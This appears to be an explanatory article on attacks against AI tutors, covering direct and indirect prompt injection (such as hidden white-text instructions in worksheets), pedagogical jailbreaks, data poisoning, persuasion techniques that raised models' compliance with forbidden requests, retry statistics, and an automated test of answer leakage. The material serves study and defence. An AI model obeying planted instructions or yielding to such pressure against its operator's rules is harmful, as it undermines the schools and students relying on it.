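# Attacks on AI tutors, and how they differ from deceiving human teachers

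## How an AI tutor works and who might attack it

An AI tutor is a language model that a school, company or teacher has set up to help students learn. The model is usually the same one that runs a general chatbot. To make it a tutor, whoever sets it up adds standing instructions about how to teach, course documents, filters, and sometimes a link to the school's software for marks and records. AI tutors give hints, explain concepts, comment on drafts and, in some schools, mark work.

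An attack on an AI tutor is an attempt to make it do something its operator has forbidden, such as giving away an answer, raising a mark or disclosing another student's details. Many attacks take no technical skill, because the attacker only has to type into a chat box.

### One message through the tutor

In the autumn of 2023, researchers gave some students at a Turkish high school a mathematics tutor called GPT Tutor, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the 2024 working paper on the trial by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, includes the tutor's instructions for one exercise, so the tutor is a useful example. The exercise asks for the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. Suppose a student opens the exercise and asks the tutor for the answer.

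The application already holds a system prompt, the standing instructions that students normally do not see. GPT Tutor's prompt required GPT-4 to ask for the student's own work before helping, start with as little information as possible, stay on topic, and never give the full solution. The same prompt also contained the full solution, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, with the four steps that lead to it and some likely mistakes.

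The researchers put the answer key next to the order to conceal it because a tutor that doesn't have the right answer gives bad hints. When they tested a version without the key, asking for the answer ten times on each of 57 problems, GPT-4 got it right only 51% of the time. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, also gave their test tutors the solution and an instruction not to reveal it. Leaving the key out gives only limited protection, since a model that can solve the exercise can produce the answer anyway.

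The model keeps no memory between turns, so each time the student sends a message, the application resends the system prompt, followed by everything the student and tutor have written so far. Zhao and colleagues write the tutor's reply at turn *i* as *t*ᵢ = *L*(*p*, *H*), where *L* is the model, *p* the tutor's prompt and *H* the conversation up to and including the new message. If a student has argued for ten turns, the model's input therefore contains all ten turns of argument, along with any concession the tutor made in an earlier turn.

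Many tutors then use retrieval, in which the application searches a store of textbooks, slides or problem sets for passages related to the question and adds them to the input. GPT Tutor did not need retrieval because teachers wrote the material for each problem directly into the prompt. Applications add uploaded files, such as an essay or a program that will not run, to the input in much the same way.

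Some operators filter the student's message before the model receives it. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a programming tutor that checks each message against 30 text patterns for familiar attack phrasing. The application then puts labelled markers around the student's code to separate it from the instructions before calling the model.

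The application may check the model's reply before showing it to the student. GPT Tutor's application passed on GPT-4's reply unchecked, so the prompt was the only safeguard. In one of the designs that Zhao and colleagues tested, a second model judges whether the draft reply gives away the answer, and if it does, a third model rewrites the draft. Maiorano's application checks the reply's form. When the tutor generates an exercise, the output must have a fixed set of fields, and the application rejects replies that contain web scripts. This check stops malformed or dangerous replies, but not a well-formed reply that gives away the answer.

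Finally, a tutor may be able to do more than converse. If it has a marking function, it takes a student's submission as text and returns a score. If it is connected to a school account, the model's output can trigger actions such as looking up a record or posting a mark.

### Instructions and data in one stream

By the time the model runs, all of this material is a single sequence of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model takes in and produces. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, a benchmark for tutoring models, write the process down in the standard form:

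P(Y | C) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎, C)

Here Y is the reply, yₜ is its *t*-th token, y₍<ₜ₎ is the tokens before that one, and C is the context, which is everything the application has assembled. The model produces each token with a probability that depends on all of C. The expression doesn't distinguish the parts of C that came from the teacher from those that came from the student. Chat systems mark where one speaker stops and another begins, but these marks are also tokens.

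*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares attacks on language models with an old attack on websites. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. David C, the post's author and the centre's technical director for platforms research, writes that "there is only ever 'next token'". He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

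David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. In his view, the model cannot be repaired as ordinary confused deputies can, so the operator has to limit what happens when someone tricks it.

He bases this argument on how models work, and he hedges it. Developers train models to rank the system prompt above the user's text, and they put markers around untrusted material. Both measures make attacks harder but don't rule them out. The technology journalist Eva Wolfangel also told the German public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk that the maker's rules and the user's input are both just text to a chatbot, so which of them prevails has to be settled each time. GPT Tutor's prompt included an order to ignore requests to role play or to override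 instructions, but that order was also just text, competing with whatever the student typed.

How reliably a rule holds therefore depends on where it is enforced. A rule stated only in the system prompt will hold some or most of the time. But if the tutor's account has no permission to change marks, no message to the model can change one through that account.

### The kinds of attack

Prompt injection is text written to make a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types this text into the chat. In a harmless case, a student might tell an AI chemistry tutor that every reply must now rhyme, and the tutor would start rhyming.

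Indirect prompt injection puts instructions in something the model reads, such as a document, a web page or a submission. David C's example is a CV with hidden text addressed to the recruiter's software. A classroom example might be a worksheet with an instruction in white type for any AI system to mention penguins. A student uploads the worksheet for a summary, and the summary mentions penguins. The student may not know the instruction is there, so it makes little sense to suspect only the person at the keyboard.

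A jailbreak is a message or conversation that gets a model to do what its rules forbid, by whatever method. If a tutor's rules confine it to mathematics and a student gets it to chat about football by presenting the topic as a word problem, that is a jailbreak, though a minor one. In *SHAPE*, Zhao and colleagues use the term "pedagogical jailbreak" for one meant to get a direct answer that the tutor was told to withhold. For example, a child might get a multiplication tutor to reveal that 7 × 8 = 56 by pretending to have already finished the worksheet.

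Students can sometimes get an answer from an AI tutor with very little effort. GPT Tutor's prompt instructed GPT-4 to confirm whether a student's proposed answer was correct. This is a reasonable rule for a tutor, but it lets a student find the answer to a four-option question in at most three guesses.

Data poisoning means planting false or malicious material in the data a model is trained on or retrieves from. If someone edits the class wiki to say that water boils at 90 °C at sea level, and the tutor retrieves from the wiki, the whole class may learn it. *Securing Educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on poisoned training data, from public pages such as Wikipedia to the small specialised sets that developers use to adapt a model to a task. Few schools train their own models, so for most of them the store of course documents is the more immediate concern.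 Unlike indirect prompt injection, poisoning needs only a false statement, not an instruction, though one document can contain both.

Researchers define these categories differently. Maiorano counts students' attempts to extract solutions as prompt injection, including blunt requests from a simulated student with a deadline. Zhao, Yu and colleagues would call much of the same behaviour a pedagogical jailbreak. It helps to check what each study counted as an attack and as a success before comparing their success rates.

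### What is protected, and from whom

The table below combines Zahid and colleagues' list of assets for education with Maiorano's description of the student attacker. The other entries follow from the route a message takes through the tutor.

| What is protected | Who might attack it | Through which input |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to exercises and tests | The student user; a classmate who passes on a message that worked | Chat messages, often over several turns; pasted or uploaded work |
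| Marks | The student user; someone with staff access | Submitted work that the model marks; the marking instructions or the gradebook |
| Age-appropriate content | The student user; a classmate on a borrowed login; an outsider | Chat messages; web pages and files that the tutor reads |
| Student records | A classmate; an outsider; someone with staff access | Chat, where the tutor can look up records; text planted in a document that a connected tutor reads; a stolen or misused staff login |
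| Accuracy of teaching | A classmate; an outsider; someone with staff access | Shared notes and public pages that feed retrieval; the course store; the system prompt |

The most studied attacker is a student typing into the chat. Maiorano assumes this student cannot see the system prompt or the model's internals, uses the normal input channels, and wants a complete solution before a deadline. He leaves out indirect prompt injection, partly because tutors mostly process what students write and usually retrieve from curated textbooks and problem sets. Leaving it out is reasonable for one study, but not for a tutor that accepts uploads, searches the web, or retrieves from course materials that students can add to. Maiorano says this work still needs to be done.

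Someone with staff access who can edit the system prompt doesn't need prompt injection. Schools can guard against this with the same separate logins, limited permissions and change records they already use for gradebooks.

Zahid and colleagues collected fifty attacks on language models and ranked the threat they pose in education. They used DREAD, a scheme that rates each attack from 0 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, ease of exploitation, number of users affected and discoverability, and averages the scores. Four attacks scored as critical: direct injection, adversarial prompts (instructions added to the input to mislead the model), multi-step jailbreaks, and token smuggling (disguising banned words so that a filter misses them). All four work through ordinary text input. The team points out that its scores are subjective. Other experts would probably score the attacks differently, so the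 ranking is better used as a checklist than as a measurement.

Their damage scale has steps for exposed data, misleading output, breaches of personal information and financial loss, but none for giving a student a correct answer the student should have worked out. The team does, however, name academic integrity among the things at risk.

### When the attacker is the student

That gap is understandable, because almost everywhere else a correct answer is what the product is supposed to give. The equation of a line is harmless, so a filter for hate speech or instructions for crime won't flag it, and a general chatbot that refused to give it would seem broken. According to *SHAPE*, the defining feature of the field is that behaviour that is safe in general use becomes restricted in tutoring because of its effect on the person who asked. Developers also build tutors on models trained to be helpful,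 so the tutor's instructions work against the model's ordinary training from the start.

The usual defense of keeping attackers out doesn't work here, because the attacker is a student with a valid login, the very person the tutor is meant to serve. He can try again the next day with different wording and tell his friends what worked.

It is also hard to tell who is attacking. A request for the full solution may come from a student who wants to skip the work or from one who is lost. *Development and Implementation of an AI Tutor To Scaffold Problem-Solving*, which describes a college chemistry tutor called STEPS, argues that novices often lack the understanding to frame a useful question and, without guidance, may fall back on asking for complete solutions. A filter that treats every such request as hostile will turn away students who need help. Maiorano makes false alarms a central measure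 for this reason.

These attacks mainly harm the attacker, except that a falsely raised mark is unfair to everyone else. The harm to the attacker may not be real, though. If students learn just as well with the answers in front of them, there is little reason to spend money on preventing pedagogical jailbreaks.

### What a withheld answer is worth

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) tested this in a trial of GPT Tutor with nearly a thousand students in about fifty ninth-, tenth- and eleventh-grade classes. The school places students in its regular classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class to one of three groups. One group practised with only textbooks and notes; another had GPT Base, a plain chat interface to GPT-4 with a short prompt telling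 it to help with the problem; and the third had GPT Tutor.

Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked through practice problems using whatever help their group was allowed, and then everyone sat an exam without laptops or notes. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem. Independent graders marked both the practice problems and the exam, and both counted towards students' grades.

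On the practice problems, the textbook group earned an average of 28% of the available marks. The GPT Base group scored 14 percentage points higher (a relative gain of 48%), and the GPT Tutor group scored 36 points higher (127%). On the exam, the textbook group averaged 32%. The GPT Base group scored 5.4 points lower (a relative loss of 17%), while the GPT Tutor group scored 0.4 points lower, which is not a statistically significant difference. The GPT Base loss is significant at the 5% level, but its standard error is 2.2 points, so the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to about 10 points.

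Evidence in the working paper suggests that GPT Base hurt learning because students copied its answers, rather than because its frequent errors taught them mistakes. Where GPT Base tended to make logical errors, students did worse on that practice problem, but the researchers found no sign that these errors lowered scores on the matching exam problem. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as logical errors did, although students following the working should have caught them. The chat logs also fit copying, since the most common message to GPT Base was a request for the answer.

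GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways. It withheld solutions from students, and it had the correct solution and the teachers' notes on common mistakes. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the protection came from withholding alone, though the evidence of copying suggests that withholding accounted for much of it. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, adds that the experiment covered one school and one subject, measured only short-term outcomes, and took place when chatbots were a novelty. According to the education think tank FutureEd, a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, had similar findings, but it had not yet been peer reviewed.

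The trial also did not test what happens when a student gets around GPT Tutor's rules. The tutor would probably then work much like GPT Base without the errors, because its prompt contains the correct solution. Practice work would look excellent, and students might not notice a problem, because those who used GPT Base did worse on the exam than the textbook group but did not think they had learned less.

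## Comparing attacks on tutors with deception of human teachers

Students were getting answers and marks they hadn't earned long before schools had AI tutors, usually by manipulating a teacher. Security specialists call this social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring someone into giving access, information or a favour. Attacks on AI tutors are similar, since the attacker mostly uses ordinary language on a target whose job is to help. But people tend to compare a model under attack with an alert, well-rested teacher, which can make the comparison misleading.

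### How people deceive and press teachers

In phishing, the attacker sends a message that seems to come from someone the teacher trusts, such as the school's IT department. The message asks for a password or links to a fake login page. Someone impersonating a parent writes or rings to ask for a child's report or to get permission for the child to leave early. Both tricks work only if the teacher doesn't check the claim another way, such as by ringing the number the school has on file.

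False excuses are a more modest form of deception, in which a student invents a family emergency or a failed upload to get an extension. The teacher usually can't verify the story, and demanding proof is unkind to students who are telling the truth. It is hard to know how often this works, because teachers never learn that the most successful excuses were false.

Students often don't need to deceive anyone to get into a school's systems. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), receives schools' reports of data breaches, and its *Insider threat of students leading to increasing number of cyber attacks* (2025) covers 215 reports of insider attacks in education between January 2022 and August 2024. An insider is someone within the organisation, such as a pupil or member of staff, as Schools Week's *Pupils behind more than half of ‘insider’ school cyber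 attacks* (2025) explains. Students caused 57% of the incidents. Stolen login details accounted for 30% of all incidents, and students were behind 97% of those, which is about 63 cases, or roughly half of the incidents students caused. In these cases, the students guessed weak passwords or found them written down. Only 5% of all incidents involved sophisticated techniques for getting past security controls.

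Another 23% came from poor data protection, which included staff leaving devices unattended and letting students use staff devices.

These are breaches that a school noticed and reported, so they exclude failed guesses and undetected thefts. They also exclude attacks by outsiders, who send much of the phishing. The Independent cites a wider count from the government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey, in which 60% of secondary schools and 44% of primary schools had identified a breach or attack. Those figures cover every type of attack, not only phishing.

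Lobbying for higher marks puts pressure on instructors but need not deceive them. Li and Zafar (2023), in *Ask and You Shall Receive*, used administrative records from a large American public university and found that male students were 18.6% more likely, in relative terms, than female students to receive a favourable grade change from an instructor. Their surveys of students and instructors showed that regrade requests were common and that men made more of them. In a controlled experiment with real incentives, men were also willing to pay more for the chance to ask.

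So asking affects marks, but the finding doesn't show that instructors gave in to undeserved requests, because some regrades correct real errors. If marking errors fall equally on men and women, the gap could mean that women leave more errors uncorrected, that men win more concessions, or both.

### How often human tutors give away answers

An AI tutor that leaks answers looks bad against a human who never does, but human tutors leak answers too.

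In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran a trial of an AI tool that suggests replies for human tutors to send. The tutors worked by text chat with pupils in grades 3 to 6 in a school district in the southern United States. They were paid, full-time staff who had been trained not to give answers away immediately. The team trained classifiers to label the tutors' 241,066 messages and found that 6% gave the final answer or an explanation of how to reach it.

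Six per cent is the rate per message, which works out to an average of between three and four such messages a session across the trial's 4,136 sessions. Some of these will have been reasonable teaching after a pupil had failed several times, although Wang and colleagues report that they didn't see tutors using answers in valuable ways, such as asking the pupil to explain why the answer was right. The classifier also made errors. It scored 0.76 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of flagged messages that were real cases with the share of real cases it found.

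Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, compared human tutors and models more directly. Their benchmark, MRBench, has 192 mathematics dialogues that stop just after a student has made a mistake or become confused. The researchers collected the next reply from the human tutor and from each of seven models, then asked four trained annotators whether each reply revealed the final answer.

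| Who replied | Share of replies that revealed the answer |
|---|---|
| Sonnet (Anthropic) | 5.2% |
| Human experts | 9.4% |
| Mistral | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 19.3% |
| Human novices (60 dialogues only) | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.0% |
| Phi3 | 26.0% |
| Gemini | 32.3% |
| GPT-4 | 46.9% |

Sonnet revealed the answer ten times and the experts eighteen times, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The novices had a harder task than it appears from the table, because their 60 dialogues were mostly about one-step sums, where almost any useful hint gives the answer away. They often withheld the answer by saying little more than "good try", and only one of their 60 replies made clear what the student should do next. A tutor can therefore have a low leakage rate without helping the student at all.

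The models in MRBench date from 2024 or earlier. No one in either study was attacking the tutor, so the figures measure how much human tutors and models reveal in ordinary use. A school that requires an AI tutor never to reveal an answer sets a stricter standard than these human tutors met.

### What persuasion does to a model

The psychologist Robert Cialdini describes seven principles that make people more likely to agree to a request. People defer to experts (authority), stay consistent with what they have already agreed to (commitment), favour those they like (liking) and return favours (reciprocity). They also want what is scarce (scarcity), copy others (social proof) and help members of their own group (unity). Students who lobby teachers use most of these. For example, a student who gets a one-day extension and then asks for a week is relying on commitment.

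In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), including Cialdini, tested the persuasion principles on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with two requests it was supposed to refuse, one for an insult and one for instructions to make a restricted drug. Each persuasive message had a control version of similar length and tone that left out the principle. Schneier (2025), in *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation*, adds that the team ran every prompt 1,000 times. Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied with 33.3% of the control messages and 72.0% of the persuasive ones. The rise was similar for both requests, from 28.1% to 67.4% for insults and from 38.5% to 76.5% for drugs.

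GPT-4o mini was not a strong model even then. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, repeated the work on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which all write out some reasoning before they reply. The new study used 126,000 conversations, with requests about six regulated substances. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. Commitment raised it from 47% to 83% and unity from 23% to 45%, while liking and reciprocity each added only 7 points. The team warns against ranking the principles by these figures, because the effect of each one depended heavily on its wording.

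The smaller overall rise fits the team's view that reasoning models resist persuasion better, but the requests had also changed. In some cases, a model identified the flattery in its written reasoning. The 35.3% baseline doesn't show how often these models help with drug synthesis in general, because the researchers picked substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied.

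Teachers and models therefore both respond to social pressure, though probably for different reasons. The experiments didn't put the same requests to both, so they can't show which is easier to persuade. Meincke and colleagues tentatively suggest that models learn this behaviour from human writing, in which people defer to experts and return favours, and from training that rewards polite and cooperative replies. A teacher may give in because she likes the student or fears a complaint from his parents. Neither experiment involved a tutor told to withhold an answer, so that case needs separate tests.

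### Six claimed differences

People who argue that AI tutors are easier to attack than teachers usually cite some of the differences in this table. The evidence for these differences is uneven, and researchers have mostly measured models outside schools.

| Claimed difference | Evidence on models | Evidence on teachers |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher can check who is asking | Measured in part: the named source of a request affects compliance | Argued for face-to-face contact; stolen logins show the limits online |
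| A teacher remembers earlier attempts | Follows from how chat systems work | Argued |
| Retrying costs a student more with a teacher | Success over repeated attempts measured, but on agents | Argued |
| One attack can work in every classroom | Same tactics measured on three companies' models | Argued |
| Hidden text affects only the model | Measured on agents | Follows from the text being invisible |
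| A teacher can consult a colleague | Argued; depends on what the operator builds | Argued |

(An agent is a model that can act by itself, for instance by browsing the web or sending messages.)

### Identity and memory

A classroom teacher knows her students' faces and voices, so a student can't pass as the head of mathematics, but a model can judge identity only from text. In the 2026 persuasion experiment, attributing a request to a famous scientist instead of a stranger raised compliance from 25% to 35%, although nothing supported the attribution. This shows that an unverified name can change what a model does, but the published example was a role-play, so it isn't a clean test of a student who claims to be a teacher.

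A teacher loses much of her advantage when she reads email, because she has only a name and some text to go on, as the model does. Phishing exploits this. An AI tutor can also have better information than the chat provides, because the application can check which account is logged in. If the application gives extra permissions only to staff accounts, a student gains none by claiming to be a teacher. A stolen staff login defeats this check, as it did in the schools that reported to the ICO.

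An AI tutor has no access to earlier conversations unless the developer has arranged to save them, so a student it refused can start again minutes later. A human teacher will probably remember the student, but she may not know that he has already asked a colleague.

### Trying again

Suppose that each attempt on a tutor has a 5% chance of success and that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the next. With success rate *p* and *n* attempts, the chance of at least one success is

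P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a filter or rule stops 95% of attacks, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 30 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The chance passes 50% at the fourteenth attempt. A student who kept trying for half an hour would probably get past the filter or rule.

Real attempts are rarely independent with the same success rate. The 5% may be an average over very different requests. If half of all requests succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 5%, but after 30 attempts at each request, only about 48% of the requests will have succeeded at least once. If θ is the success rate of a particular request, the average chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − E[(1 − θ)ⁿ], where E means the average over requests. This is never higher than it would be if every request had the average rate, and the gap grows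 as the requests vary more.

Researchers who study repeated attempts include this variation in their models. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats each harmful request as having its own unknown success probability. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why the average across requests improves so slowly. For any one request, the chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially, but a group of requests with very low success rates slows the average improvement.

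The same pattern appears in tests by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers try to inject instructions into agents. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol come from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The formula above gives the values in the last column.

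| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

Assuming that attempts are independent overstates the danger here, slightly at ten attempts and greatly at a hundred. On Opus 4.5, an attacker is still about seven times as likely to succeed within ten attempts as in one. In the July 2026 results that Schneier posted, attackers got past Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, less often than they got past GPT-5.6 Sol in a single attempt.

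Earlier attempts can also make later ones more likely to succeed. In a conversation, an attacker can build on a partial concession or change approach after seeing why the tutor refused. VentureBeat reports that in a test by Promptfoo, a maker of AI testing tools, the jailbreak success rate for GPT-5.2 rose from a 4.3% baseline to 78.5% in conversations of several turns. The exact numbers deserve some caution because they come from a vendor's test reported in the trade press, but the 5% calculation would not account for an effect of this kind.

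Attackers can sometimes get an answer by resending a message that was refused, because a model picks its words partly at random. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for phrases of refusal. The rate was 50% when another model, Qwen3, judged whether the replies actually answered the request, and 42% in an informal reading by the researchers. A retry figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the test measured success.

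Willison (2026), a programmer who writes often about prompt injection, discussed an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 injection attempts. If those attempts were independent and typical of future ones, the success rate would almost certainly be below about 0.05%. Willison still wouldn't use such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might succeed.

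A teacher is different because she learns from each request. Suppose that one in ten students who ask for the full answer is trying to avoid the work, and that after receiving a hint, such a student asks again nine times in ten, while an honest student does so two times in ten. At the first request, the teacher should think there is a 10% chance that the student is avoiding the work. After the second it is 33%, and after the third it is 69%. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones are similar, a sensible teacher stops giving hints at the third request and asks to see the student's working, so his fourth attempt is less likely to succeed than his first.

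Asking a teacher also carries a risk, because the student has to do it in person or under his own name, and a teacher who feels cheated may trust him less for the rest of the year. This argument is plausible, but it isn't based on measurement. Persistence sometimes works on people too, as when a tired instructor changes a mark to end the correspondence. An AI tutor also doesn't have to treat each conversation as new, since an operator could have the application count refused requests across conversations and alert a teacher at the third.

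### Scale, hidden text and a second opinion

If a company sells the same tutor to a thousand schools, a message that gets around it at one school has a good chance of working at the others. A student can post the message online, and classmates need no skill to use it. Excuses are harder to reuse because teachers differ in which ones they believe. The closest evidence is from the 2026 persuasion experiment, in which all seven principles raised compliance on all three companies' models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. But the experiment measured average effects on drug requests and did not test whether a single message works across classrooms.

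The difference in scale between attacking AI tutors and deceiving human teachers is fairly small, because a phishing email can also be sent to every teacher in the country. AI tutors are easier to fix, because the company can change the system prompt or the model once for every school. Schools have to warn teachers individually, and some won't read the warning.

Hidden text is the clearest example of an attack that works on a model but can't work the same way on a person. A model reads instructions typed in white on a white page, which look like blank space to a teacher. If she did find a line telling any AI marker to be generous, she would treat it as evidence of cheating.

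How well the trick works depends heavily on the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites tests by Anthropic, which makes Claude, in which an Opus 5 browsing agent resisted injections such as hidden text on web pages in all 129 scenarios. Cheaper models may do much worse. In the results Schneier posted, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of that model, but 43.9% on the version called Luna. A school whose tutor runs on an inexpensive model shouldn't rely on the best published figure. All these tests used agents, and none measured injection into marked schoolwork.

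People do obey instructions in documents that look official. A letter on school notepaper asking the office to update a parent's phone number may well work without any hidden text.

Finally, a teacher can delay her answer while she asks the head of year whether other staff have heard the same story, or rings the parent. An AI tutor normally replies within seconds, and it can refer a request to a person only if the developer has built a way to do so. But a teacher can also decide not to ask anyone, and a student who lobbies for marks hopes to exploit that discretion. Students can't talk an AI tutor into granting an extension if it has no power to change deadlines.

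### Where the teacher is the weaker target

The ICO's figures describe attacks that have no close equivalent in a chat with an AI tutor, such as using a password that a teacher wrote on a note or a laptop left open in an empty classroom. Outsiders can also email a teacher directly, whereas many AI tutors are open only to people with a school login.

Teachers also usually have much wider access than AI tutors. In one of the ICO's cases, a student used a staff login to get into a college's information system and read, changed or erased the records of over 9,000 people, some of whom had only applied to study there. The records included addresses, health data and notes of concerns about children's safety. A tutor with access only to the current exercise couldn't have exposed them.

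Some AI tutors may also be better than some people at withholding answers. In MRBench, Sonnet revealed answers in 5% of its replies and the novice tutors in 20% of theirs. The two sets of dialogues differed in difficulty, so the true gap may be smaller. Even so, a well-chosen model might reveal fewer answers than an inexperienced human tutor in ordinary use, although these results are weak evidence of how either would respond to an attack.

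Teachers also get tired and feel sorry for people, and after refusing a student they have to go on working with him and sometimes his parents. A model has no relationship to protect, so a student can apply these pressures to it only through text. The persuasion experiments show that text alone can be enough to sway a model, but an operator can reduce its effect by changing the model or the prompt. A school can't reduce a teacher's sympathy in the same way.

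### A stolen login that changes the tutor

An attacker can reach an AI tutor through the teacher who manages it. Suppose a student finds a teacher's password on a note under her keyboard. He logs in to the page where she sets up the class's AI tutor and removes the instruction to withhold solutions. The tutor then gives full answers to everyone in the class.

The model is following its system prompt, as it should, so this is not a jailbreak, and a filter that looks for attack phrasing will find nothing. The student needed to succeed only once, and the change to the prompt lasts until someone notices it. If the system logs changes, this one appears under the teacher's name. The student could also plant a false formula in the course notes or, if the tutor marks work, make the marking instructions more lenient.

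In the ICO's college case, a student stole a staff login and used it to alter records. The ICO did not describe anyone changing an AI tutor's settings, but a stolen login would presumably allow that too if the same password protects the settings page.

Testing the tutor's replies to hostile messages would not reveal this weakness. The school has to protect the login, for example by requiring a code from the teacher's phone as well as the password. It can also have the system notify the teacher whenever anyone edits the tutor's instructions, and send that notice somewhere other than the account that made the change.

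## Testing whether a tutor gives up the answer under pressure

A student with a stolen staff login can delete the tutor's rule against giving answers, but most students have only the chat box and have to persuade the tutor to break the rule. Whoever runs the tutor needs to know how often they succeed.

Teachers who build their own tutors often don't find out whether the tutor will give up the answer under pressure. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) covers more than 17,000 messages to educational chatbots and compares what educators tried in testing with what users later typed. The educators' tests covered 91% of users' patterns of intended use, but only 26% of their adversarial patterns. In 92% of the cases where users got a bot to hand over answers, the bot's prompt already forbade direct answers.

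Zhao and colleagues have published a way to automate the missing test. Their method is fairly cheap to copy, since the experiments took two weeks and about $200 of computing.

### The student, the tutor and the judge

The test puts two language models in conversation, one playing a student who wants the answer and the other acting as the tutor. A third model, the judge, reads along. Each turn has three steps:

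1. The student model sends the tutor a message.
2. The tutor replies.
3. The judge checks both messages for the final answer. If either contains it, the conversation ends. Otherwise the student model tries again, up to a limit on turns.

The 240 problems come from GSM8K, a public collection of school math word problems. Zhao and colleagues measured difficulty by how often a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, solved each problem, and drew 60 problems from each quarter of that scale (0–25% of attempts solved, 25–50%, and so on).

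The tutor's prompt, like GPT Tutor's, contains the answer and an instruction to withhold it, but it also includes a warning that the student will beg, mislead and pretend to be stuck. Few school tutors have such a specific warning, so the leakage rates below come from tutors that were, if anything, better prepared than usual.

The judge works in two stages. A simple program first looks for the digits of the final answer. If it finds them, Llama-3.1-70B decides whether the message really gives the answer away, because the same number can appear for an innocent reason, such as being in the question. To check the judge, two people labelled 30 student messages and 30 tutor replies. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

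κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of examples on which two raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement. The judge scored 0.88 on student messages and 0.81 on tutor replies. Those are good scores, but agreement on new conversations could be lower, because the team revised the judge's instructions until agreement was high and 30 examples is a small sample.

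The main result is the leakage rate, the share of conversations in which the tutor reveals the final answer, averaged over three runs.

### Six ways of asking

The simplest version of the test uses a fixed set of student messages that the researchers wrote in advance. They sorted these messages into six techniques and tried each on six tutors, all open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

| Technique | What the student does | Average leakage |
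|---|---|---|
| Contextual manipulation | Invents facts or circumstances that make disclosure seem necessary for learning | 74% |
| Interpersonal influence | Uses rapport, trust or praise | 67% |
| Request shaping | Presents disclosure as a reasonable part of some other task | 66% |
| Intentional wrong answer | States a false answer to provoke a correction | 64% |
| Direct request | Demands the answer | 50% |
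| Emotional threat | Claims distress, urgency or bad consequences | 47% |

Contextual manipulation also worked faster. In conversations where the tutor gave in, it took 5.1 turns on average, compared with 9.7 for emotional threats.

The averages across tutors hide large differences. Direct requests got the answer from Qwen2.5-7B in 77% of conversations but from the larger Qwen2.5-32B in only 6%. Contextual manipulation got the answer from Qwen2.5-32B 71% of the time, so a tester who used only direct requests would wrongly conclude that it was nearly secure.

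The ranking of techniques also varies between studies. *Mitigating Scaffolding Collapse in Socratic Tutors via Representation Alignment* (Shao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on Qwen3-8B, with a student model that changes its approach after each failure. Direct requests succeeded most often, in 68% of conversations, followed by gradual extraction of the solution at 61%. Pretending to have mastered the material, trying to change the tutor's role and applying emotional pressure each succeeded in 33% to 36%. The study counts more than giving away the final answer as failure, so its rates aren't comparable with those in the table. Emotional pressure came last in both studies, but the rest of the order was mostly different, so a tester should try every technique on the model in question.

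### Tutors trained to withhold answers

Three of the six tutors that Zhao and colleagues tested had extra training for teaching. MathDial-SFT learned by imitating dialogues from MathDial, a collection in which human teachers tutor simulated students. SocraticLM learned from examples of teaching through questions.

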